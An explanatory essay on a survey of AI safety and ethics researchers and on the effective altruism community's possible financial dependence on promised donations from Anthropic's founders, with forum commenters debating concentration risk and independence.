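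Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues say in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) that AI safety has broadened in response to its critics and now includes more work on governance and on how people and institutions use AI. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of people less than other researchers did, and worked across disciplines less often. The team recruited participants mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so people who avoid the other side were probably less likely to take part. Since Ahmed and colleagues began their study, the field may have become larger and more varied but kept some of its old habits about what counts as evidence.

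### Money from Anthropic

The argument about growth may soon matter less than the roughly $100 billion in shares that Anthropic's founders have promised. CEA wanted more donors because dependence on Coefficient Giving left EA with what it called a single point of failure, but its own efforts have raised fairly small sums by comparison. The Animal Welfare Fund, which CEA now runs, raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the three years before.

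Promised donations are much easier to count than actual ones, since the founders' promise isn't binding and employees who sign the 10% Pledge don't have to report their gifts. In May 2026 Denkenberger, replying to hbesceli, said that Anthropic might become EA's financial centre but was so far one "only in expectation".

Even if the founders gave away only 2% of the promised shares each year, they would give about $2 billion annually, as much as all effective giving in MacAskill's recent estimate. Denkenberger said many people in EA were desperately hoping for the stock market listing so that they could save lives, spare animals from suffering, prepare for pandemics and pay for much more AI safety work. Another commenter hoped some donors would support criticism and a wider range of views within EA, which few organisations have reason to fund for themselves.

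Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was more worried. He thought Anthropic was already EA's unofficial centre of culture, money and leadership, and that the rest of EA might end up mainly supplying it with recruits. He saw this as another reason not to judge student groups by the jobs their members get, because a group could look more and more successful while sending its best people to one company. Denkenberger doubted that it had gone that far, since Anthropic accounted for a tiny share of the jobs that 80,000 Hours recommended and Anthropic staff didn't dominate the Forum. Michael Dickens agreed that Anthropic was not yet the cultural centre but thought money could make it one. He considered that dangerous because he thought the typical views on AI at Anthropic were far too reckless.

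Having dozens of donors instead of one would help only partly. They would probably support different causes, so an organisation that one donor turned down could ask another. But most of their wealth depends on the same share price. If that price halved, the $2 billion a year would fall to $1 billion, and every organisation that had hired staff expecting those gifts would be affected at once. Donors could reduce this risk by selling shares early, investing the proceeds elsewhere and making multi-year grants.

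Selling the shares would not make charities much freer to criticise the company if they hoped for another grant from its founders. CEA has the same difficulty with Coefficient Giving. Large donors independent of the founders and of Coefficient Giving would make it easier to disagree with either.
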